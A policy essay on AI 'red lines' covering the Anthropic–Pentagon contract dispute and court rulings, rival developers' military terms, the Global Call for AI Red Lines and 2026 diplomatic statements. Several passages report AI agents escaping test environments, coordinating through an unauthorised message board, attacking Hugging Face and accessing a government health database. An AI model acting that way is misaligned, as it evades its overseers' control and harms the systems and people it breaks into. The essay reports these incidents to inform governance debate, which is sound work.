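In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology when they announced the measures. In a four-page risk memorandum written after those announcements, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days later he sent a friendly email, which was inconsistent with his description of the company as an unacceptable threat.

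The government's technical case had also weakened. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but the company provided undisputed evidence that it couldn't access or alter a model after delivery. The government's lawyers instead cited the risk that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests every version before using it and decides when to install it.

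Lin's ruling protects a company's right to argue for a red line without suffering retaliation, but it doesn't protect the red line itself. She did not order the government to accept Anthropic's limits, and she wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier.

The appeals court disagreed about why the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog report that quotes the opinion at length, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao concluded for the majority that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI safety. They didn't doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

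Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should mean something deceptive, because it appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage", whereas Anthropic had enforced its contract openly. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

Her warning matters more for red lines than the argument over one verb. If the majority is right, the government has legal grounds to exclude a developer as a security risk for refusing to remove a limit, even if the developer says nothing publicly. CCIA, a technology industry group, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves other contractors uncertain too.

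On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive branch (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

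### What refusing cost

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50% to 100% and cost it several billion dollars in 2026. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the measures.

The eventual loss was probably smaller, because Lin suspended most of the measures within a month. The government also cited reports that Anthropic's revenue was growing, and some customers may have admired the refusal. The government still wanted the company's technology. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it.

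But Amodei didn't know any of this when he refused on 26 February. He did know that Hegseth had threatened to blacklist Anthropic. His refusal is a more convincing example of a company keeping a commitment despite a risk to its business than any of the voluntary commitments made at the White House or in Seoul. It doesn't show that Anthropic will keep every promise that could hurt its business, since it withdrew its commitment to pause development in the same month.

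### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI, Google and xAI also received Pentagon awards of up to $200 million each in July 2025. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work on 27 February, within hours of the blacklisting.

None of the three has published its full contract. OpenAI released extracts, while the terms for Google and xAI come from press reports.

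| Developer | General rule | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the dispute | Uses its policy permits | No mass surveillance | No lethal autonomous warfare |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased personal data | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
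| Google | Any lawful government purpose | Not intended for mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight | Not intended for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight |
| xAI | All lawful uses | No publicly known exception | No publicly known exception |

OpenAI said it had the same red lines as Anthropic, but its limit on weapons is weaker. It applies only where existing rules already require human control, and the Pentagon's directive allows fully autonomous weapons if they pass its reviews. OpenAI said its contract fixed the rules as they stood at signing, which would prevent the Pentagon from loosening them later but wouldn't restrict anything they already permitted.

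The surveillance limit is better. OpenAI added the explicit reference to purchased data in early March, after critics attacked the original wording. The change addressed the same legal gap Amodei had described and shows that the Pentagon could accept a specific restriction when a supplier also accepted the department's general rule.

OpenAI also relied on technical controls. It planned to provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safety filters and involve security-cleared staff. A cloud model would be hard to use in a drone that has lost its radio link, so cloud-only access might restrict some weapons more effectively than Anthropic's contract had. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". He later apologised for the memo, which he had written within hours of the blacklisting.

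These controls make the government's case against Anthropic harder to understand. A supplier that runs a model's filters has more continuing influence over the model than one that hands it over and loses access. The Pentagon could answer that it trusted OpenAI because OpenAI had accepted its authority over lawful use. In that case, the security risk depended far more on the supplier's attitude than on its technical power.

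Google's reported wording is the loosest of the three limits on weapons and surveillance. "Appropriate" oversight is undefined, and the agreement reportedly gave Google no right to veto lawful operations.

### The employees' letter

In late February, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They accused the Pentagon of trying to make each company fear that the other would give in. They asked their leaders to stand together and refuse to allow domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight.

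The signatories had identified Anthropic's main weakness, which was that a company refusing alone can keep its own model out of a weapon but can't stop the buyer from using another. If all the leading developers had refused, the Pentagon would have had to compromise, wait or use a weaker system. OpenAI's agreement ended that possibility almost immediately.

The letter may still have helped. OpenAI had to explain its terms to its own staff, and it tightened the surveillance clause within days. It also faced intense outside criticism, so how much the employees contributed to the change is unknown. On 13 March, employees of both companies filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

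### Whether any declaration played a part

Neither Amodei's statement of 26 February nor the employees' letter cites a UN resolution, CCW text or expert declaration on AI. Lin's ruling rests on the US Constitution and US procurement law. The appeals court's reasoning does too, according to published accounts.

Some of the many briefs from outside groups may refer to international texts. The docket lists Marc Rotenberg among the attorneys, presumably the same Rotenberg who led EPIC when its coalition released the Universal Guidelines in 2018. Catholic theologians supported the request for a rehearing, arguing that Anthropic's position conformed with Catholic teaching (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). But there is no sign that any declaration on AI affected either ruling.

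Anthropic's limits also predate the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* of September 2025, so that declaration can't have caused them. Earlier declarations could have influenced them indirectly, because AI researchers had been signing statements against autonomous weapons since 2015. But Amodei's wording suggests a different source. He wrote of "selecting and engaging targets", which closely follows the Pentagon's own 2012 definition, and he didn't use the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control".

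The Pentagon demanded permission for all *lawful* uses. If Congress or a treaty in force for the United States had outlawed fully autonomous weapons, that demand would not have covered them, and neither Anthropic nor the company that replaced it would have needed a separate limit.

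## The call for an international agreement by the end of 2026

In September 2025, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments for international prohibitions by the end of 2026. If a treaty of this kind had outlawed fully autonomous weapons, Anthropic would not later have had to defend its own limit on them.

### What the campaign asked for

Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced the Call at a UN meeting on 22 September 2025. The campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), names three organisers: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), the governance non-profit The Future Society, and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. More than 200 people and 70 organisations signed at the launch, and those totals have since grown to more than 300 people and 90 organisations.

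Some of the signatories work at companies that build frontier models, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security. But Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign, so none of the three companies had committed itself to the call. The Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, signed as an organisation. It had also signed the Seoul pledge, but by December 2025 it had not published the safety framework it promised there.

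The signatories want "clear and verifiable red lines" with working enforcement. The organisers add that a treaty should contain a list of prohibitions, a way to audit compliance, and an independent body to oversee it. They chose 2026 partly because of a forecast, cited in a Google DeepMind evaluation, of when AI might be able to replicate and spread on the internet by itself. The forecast's earliest date was late 2025 and its median was 2027.

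The campaign's website gives ten examples of red lines without endorsing any particular one, and leaves the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. Six examples concern uses: nuclear command, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, AI posing as human, harm to children, and mass persuasion by systems better at it than human experts. The other four concern hacking, weapons of mass destruction, self-replication, and systems that nobody can shut down. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* mocked the campaign's reluctance to endorse specific red lines.

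Leaving the list open surely helped attract signatories, since a former president and a laboratory's chief scientist can both want limits on AI while disagreeing about whether to ban autonomous weapons. But a signature on the Call doesn't show which limits the signatory would accept.

Several of the examples would also be hard to apply. The hacking example would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking and then sold it with safeguards, and would presumably call that a controlled release. The nuclear example covers launch authority and other "critical command-and-control decisions", and the campaign says the United States and China have already accepted this principle. But Biden and Xi's statement in Lima covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

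### One prohibition instead of a list

A month after the Call, the Future of Life Institute released a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks. Fortune's *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* quotes its single demand, "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and controllable, and until there was "strong public buy-in". These conditions make it a moratorium, not strictly a red line.

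Signing this statement meant accepting a definite restriction, unlike signing the Global Call. The restriction would also require far more of developers than most of the Call's examples, since several companies openly intend to build superintelligence.

The prohibition would be hard to apply because a regulator would have to recognise superintelligence before anyone had built it. Developers don't know exactly what a model will be able to do before they train it, so a workable law would need to restrict something that inspectors can measure earlier. One way to do this is the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, which would limit the scale of training and some kinds of research. It would leave current applications of AI available, so it is less sweeping than the word "prohibition" may suggest. The statement's conditions for lifting the ban are also vague, because they don't specify who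 would judge whether scientists agreed or how large a public majority would count as buy-in.

### The campaign's timetable

The organisers of the Global Call suggested a series of steps that would have ended in December 2026 with either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a group of willing states starting them. Even if every step had succeeded, treaty talks would have only just begun by the date the signatories wanted an agreement in operation.

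| Suggested step | When | Result by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| States endorse first red lines at India's AI summit | February | A voluntary declaration, mostly about access to AI and its benefits |
| The UN's scientific panel describes a consensus on verifiable red lines | Before the Geneva meeting | No known list; later briefs on AI agents and on capacity-building |
| The UN Global Dialogue in Geneva defines red lines in an outcome document | July | A wide discussion, but no known agreed list |
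| The General Assembly invites negotiations, or willing states launch them | December | Neither, though two groups of states issued weaker statements |

More than 80 governments and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration from the Delhi summit. Its broad support is probably connected to its lack of prohibitions, since the American government had already criticised international efforts that it thought would burden its companies.

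The scientific panel was unlikely to draft red lines. The General Assembly had asked it for work that was relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", and a list of things that states should ban would have been hard to reconcile with that instruction. The panel can still establish what has happened. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), it published a brief in September on how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and attacked Hugging Face. That account would help a government draft a rule on loss of control, but the government would still have to decide what to prohibit.

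The Geneva Dialogue also had a limited mandate. The General Assembly set it up for discussion and restricted both the Dialogue and the panel to non-military AI, which excluded autonomous weapons and nuclear command, two of the campaign's ten examples. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries there had never before taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Governments are seldom ready to negotiate prohibitions at their first meeting on a subject.

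### Two statements by willing states

The campaign planned to rely on a coalition of willing states if the UN moved too slowly, and something like that coalition began to form in the autumn of 2026. On 21 September, leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the President of the Republic of Finland published. The countries included Kenya, Singapore, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates as well as European states. A day later the number of countries had reached 21, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

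The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This is close to a capability red line, but the leaders did not propose that anyone should have to stop when a threshold is crossed.

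The second statement came from Paris on 9 November, where President Emmanuel Macron brought together governments, AI companies and researchers. The French presidency published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government published the same text as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which lists nine states and nine companies as signatories. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. Two weeks later Macron claimed 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

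Some of the Paris commitments would require little change. Developers promise to support evaluation by qualified outsiders, but only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already allows outside testing on its own terms can continue as before. Signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which requires nothing yet in countries without such standards.

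The shutdown clause is more specific. Developers commit to having a reliable way to switch off any model they run, including models still in training or used only by their own staff. The clause would cover an unreleased agent that escaped from a laboratory's tests, as OpenAI's did. But the companies don't specify when they would have to use the mechanism. The "termination obligation" in the Universal Guidelines of 2018 specified when an institution must shut a system down, but didn't require anyone to prepare a way to do so.

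CeSIA, which co-organised the Global Call, fairly complained that the Paris text lacked means of enforcement and contained no shared limits on risk. This suggests the campaign had little influence on the outcome, since CeSIA is based in Paris and had spent a year asking governments for such limits. The Paris signatories named the efforts they were building on, including the Seoul commitments, a G7 meeting in Evian, a session of the UN Security Council and the leaders' call of September. They did not name the Global Call, the Delhi summit, the UN panel or the Geneva Dialogue.

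Other events explain the two statements better than the campaign does. The campaign's organisers had been asking for action since 2025, but most of these leaders acted only after AI agents broke into real systems in the summer of 2026. The leaders' September text refers to such incidents and to warnings from scientists and company executives. The organisers report contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries, so the campaign may have made some diplomats more ready to respond, but neither statement uses the phrase "red line".

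### Six workshops and six subjects

The campaign's own evidence of progress comes from six workshops that it convened in New York, London, Singapore, Delhi and Paris within six months. Its organisers report that the same six risk domains "surfaced independently" every time:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- offensive hacking
- lethal autonomous weapons
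- mass manipulation
- children's safety

They see this as potential convergence on what counts as unacceptable.

"Independently" is too strong, because the campaign organised the meetings and the London participants worked in a session that explicitly built on the Call. The Beijing scientists' 2024 statement had already covered hacking, loss of control and weapons of mass destruction, and campaigners had opposed autonomous weapons for over a decade. People who follow AI policy would probably name these four subjects whether or not they had reached their views separately. The agreement on manipulation and children is more informative, because earlier declarations on frontier AI gave those subjects less attention. The campaign's example on children's safety closely resembles a recommendation from the London workshop, including the demand for a children's rights assessment before release, so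 the organisers apparently learned from the participants.

The London results also match the list of six less closely than the campaign suggests. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, which reports on that December 2025 session of 76 experts from 16 countries, has seven headings. One combines manipulation with children's safety, and two others, on AI control of critical infrastructure and on human rights and justice, have no counterpart among the six. The six also omit mass surveillance, although the campaign says every UNESCO member has already accepted a prohibition on it.

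The organisers say the workshop's attendees included representatives of the EU, Britain, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada, Denmark and UNESCO, and researchers from frontier companies in the United States and "the East". They don't mention officials of the American or Chinese governments. People who accept an invitation to a workshop on red lines are also more likely than most people to support them.

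Governments can agree on a domain of risk without agreeing on a rule. For example, two governments may both call loss of control unacceptable, but one may ban models that can copy themselves while the other requires only an off switch. In their survey of twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found national documents that already differed in this way.

Participants in London discussed more exact rules, which were more contentious. One proposal would ban systems that update their own weights in real time. Another would keep advanced models away from large financial and cloud-computing services to stop the models from gathering resources for themselves. As written, the second might prohibit an ordinary business agent that rents a server when a website gets busy. The Future Society warns that the specific lines "do not represent full consensus among participants".

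The participants also noted that AI had already begun to help improve AI, so any threshold for self-improvement would look arbitrary. They expected governments to claim exemptions for national security, and thought a universal rule on loss of control would need coordination between the United States and China. One of their recommendations was that regulators begin by measuring whether companies keep to the limits in their own safety frameworks. This avoids most of these problems because it requires no new definition or treaty.

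### Washington and Beijing

AI had become a routine subject at the UN by September 2026. The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of 194 statements in that month's general debate mentioned it, up from five in 2022. On 23 September, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

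The Council can impose obligations on every UN member, but the United States and China each have a veto, and they took opposite positions at the meeting. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", while China favours international arrangements through the UN. Trump had promoted what he called "Super Intelligence" at the UN that week while other leaders pressed for safeguards (Euronews, *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

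Neither Trump nor Xi had changed position by November. When they met in Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary claimed that they had also agreed on human involvement in military AI, but a shared preference about weapons is not a rule for developers. The Global Call's website lists Vice-President JD Vance among leaders who have voiced support for binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with his government's conduct.

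Xi's position is hard to test, because China risks little by supporting human control and UN oversight while the United States is blocking both. An offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres would be much better evidence of China's commitment, but China is not known to have made one.

In September the two governments agreed on a narrower measure, a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. It doesn't limit what either of them can build. If an AI agent being tested at an American company escaped and broke into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing would see an attack from American servers and might suspect the American government. A quick message explaining that a company had lost control of its software could prevent retaliation and might help the bank stop the agent. Both governments benefit from such a channel even if they distrust each other, which is probably why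 they could agree on it.

The warning channel is closer to the Paris Call, whose signatories also want early-warning systems for serious incidents, than to the Global Call. Governments with very different views of regulation seem able to agree that they should tell one another when something has gone wrong.

### The EU, smaller states and Bridgetown

The European Union already has many of the rules an agreement would contain, including bans on some uses and duties for developers of the largest models. It would give up less than most by joining one, and its companies would gain if foreign competitors had to meet similar rules. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, signed the September call. Macron went further on enforcement and argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before entering a market. The Beijing scientists had proposed a similar use of market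 access in 2024.

Countries without frontier developers raised different concerns at a summit on AI safety that Barbados and the UN hosted in Bridgetown on 23 November. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that small states seldom get to help write the rules that affect them. An interviewer asked whether an AI laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the laboratory's models in an emergency. She answered yes to both, and said the ability to stop using a system "has to be a condition of the sale".

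The two measures would deal with different dangers. A kill switch would help if a model that Barbados had bought for its hospitals or ports began to malfunction, but not if an agent attacked the bank from a server in another country. In that case, a rule on who pays would matter more. The Paris signatories recognised the need to clarify responsibility for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage, but did not decide who should be liable.

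The summit's text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, is mostly about AI capacity. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the text urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in building that capacity in poorer countries. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power, and asked for support for an international effort to keep frontier models under human control. The emphasis on access is reasonable from their point of view. The UN panel had just reported that AI models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many languages from Africa and the Caribbean, and a country without its own computers or testers can't measure these differences.

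Guterres asked member states to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". He wanted them to finish it within a year, a deadline also reported in Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). He suggested starting with agreement on safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). His full list also includes transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that can't afford to apply the rules.

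Guterres's framework contains much of what advocates of audits want, but no prohibitions. He did repeat at Bridgetown that autonomous weapons are "absolutely unacceptable", two days after the talks in Geneva closed without a mandate to negotiate the treaty he had wanted by 2026. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to keep to the deadline he set for the framework.

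### The case against an agreement

Transformer wrote that the Global Call was unlikely to change much, largely because of American opposition, and Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* expressed doubt that either the United States or China would restrain its developers. Both predictions have been right so far. No treaty can bind the United States without its consent, and joining one normally requires approval by two thirds of the Senate. An agreement without the United States would not cover most of the leading developers.

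Advocates can reply that a rule may affect American companies even if it doesn't bind their government. OpenAI and Anthropic have to answer the EU's questions because they sell in Europe, and they signed the Paris Call although the United States did not. If enough large markets required the same safeguards, many companies would probably adopt them everywhere. But this works best for products, because a government has little power over a model that a foreign company uses only in its own laboratory or supplies only to its own country's army. The American government could also retaliate against countries that shut out American companies.

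The campaign's organisers also point to the Mine Ban Treaty, which middle-sized states concluded without the largest military powers. The comparison is weaker than it looks because countries that joined the mine ban destroyed their own mines, whereas most of the countries calling for control of frontier AI have no frontier models to give up. Their agreement would have to work through markets, procurement or pressure on others.

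Other sceptics think an agreement would be harmful even if the United States signed it. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, recommends in *AI Dialogue with China* talking to Beijing but signing nothing. It argues that violations would be nearly impossible to detect, so the side that kept its word would fall behind the side that cheated. Countries that signed naval treaties between the world wars could at least count tonnage, it points out, but AI has no equivalent. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) similarly expect that regulations, especially any proposed by China, would disadvantage the United States more. A contributor to Lawfare suggests that a well-meant treaty could endanger American leadership in AI.

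Detection deters a government less when it has more to gain from cheating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government would gain 10 from secretly breaking an agreement and face a penalty of 30 if caught. On average, it would lose by cheating if inspectors caught more than one violation in three. If a secret lead in AI were worth 100, even certain detection wouldn't deter the government, because it would keep a lead worth more than the penalty. R Street assumes that the chance of detection is close to zero, whereas Scher and colleagues rely on verification to raise it.

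R Street seems too pessimistic about verifying limits on computing power. It correctly objects that counting a model's parameters reveals little about what the model can do, but the main proposals for verification would monitor chips instead, and large data centres are hard to hide. Its argument is stronger for limits on what models can do and on how police forces or armies use them, since nobody has a reliable way to check these things in a rival country. The sceptics' objection therefore applies more to most of the campaign's ten examples than to a limit on large training runs, which isn't one of the ten.

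The design of a limit also affects whether it would hurt the United States more than China. A cap on training slightly above the level of today's best American models would soon stop American developers but let Chinese developers keep improving until they reached it. The American lead would shrink even if both countries complied. An American government that saw AI mainly as a race would have good reason to refuse such a cap, though one that feared losing control of its own companies' models might accept it.

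Another objection is that the Call is too vague. If governments can choose which lines to draw, they may choose ones nobody intended to cross and then announce success. The UN's declaration on cloning, which the campaign cites as a precedent, let each government decide which kinds of cloning it covered. The six workshop domains carry the same risk, since almost any government could declare itself against "loss of control" without changing its policies.

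A vague agreement can still be a first step. In 1985 governments signed a convention to protect the ozone layer that did not require them to cut any chemical, and two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts. This is the best precedent for the campaign's approach, but in the meantime the discovery of the ozone hole had alarmed governments, and manufacturers were developing substitutes. The talks on autonomous weapons are less encouraging. States endorsed general principles in 2019 and seven years later had still not agreed to negotiate a prohibition. The break-ins of 2026 may have alarmed governments somewhat as the ozone hole did, but companies have no substitute for a more capable model.

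### The deadline in December 2026

By 5 December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement that the Global Call asked for, and neither of the campaign's two final steps had happened. The General Assembly decides by majority, so it could still pass a resolution before the end of the year, even over American opposition. But the campaign wanted a resolution that welcomed a set of red lines and invited negotiations on them, and no UN body had produced such a set.

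The next dates are in 2027. The year Guterres gave for a risk framework ends that November. The states that signed in Paris have promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models but have not set a date for it. Britain wants to take international standards for AI to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). Unlike the Paris group, the G20 includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus.
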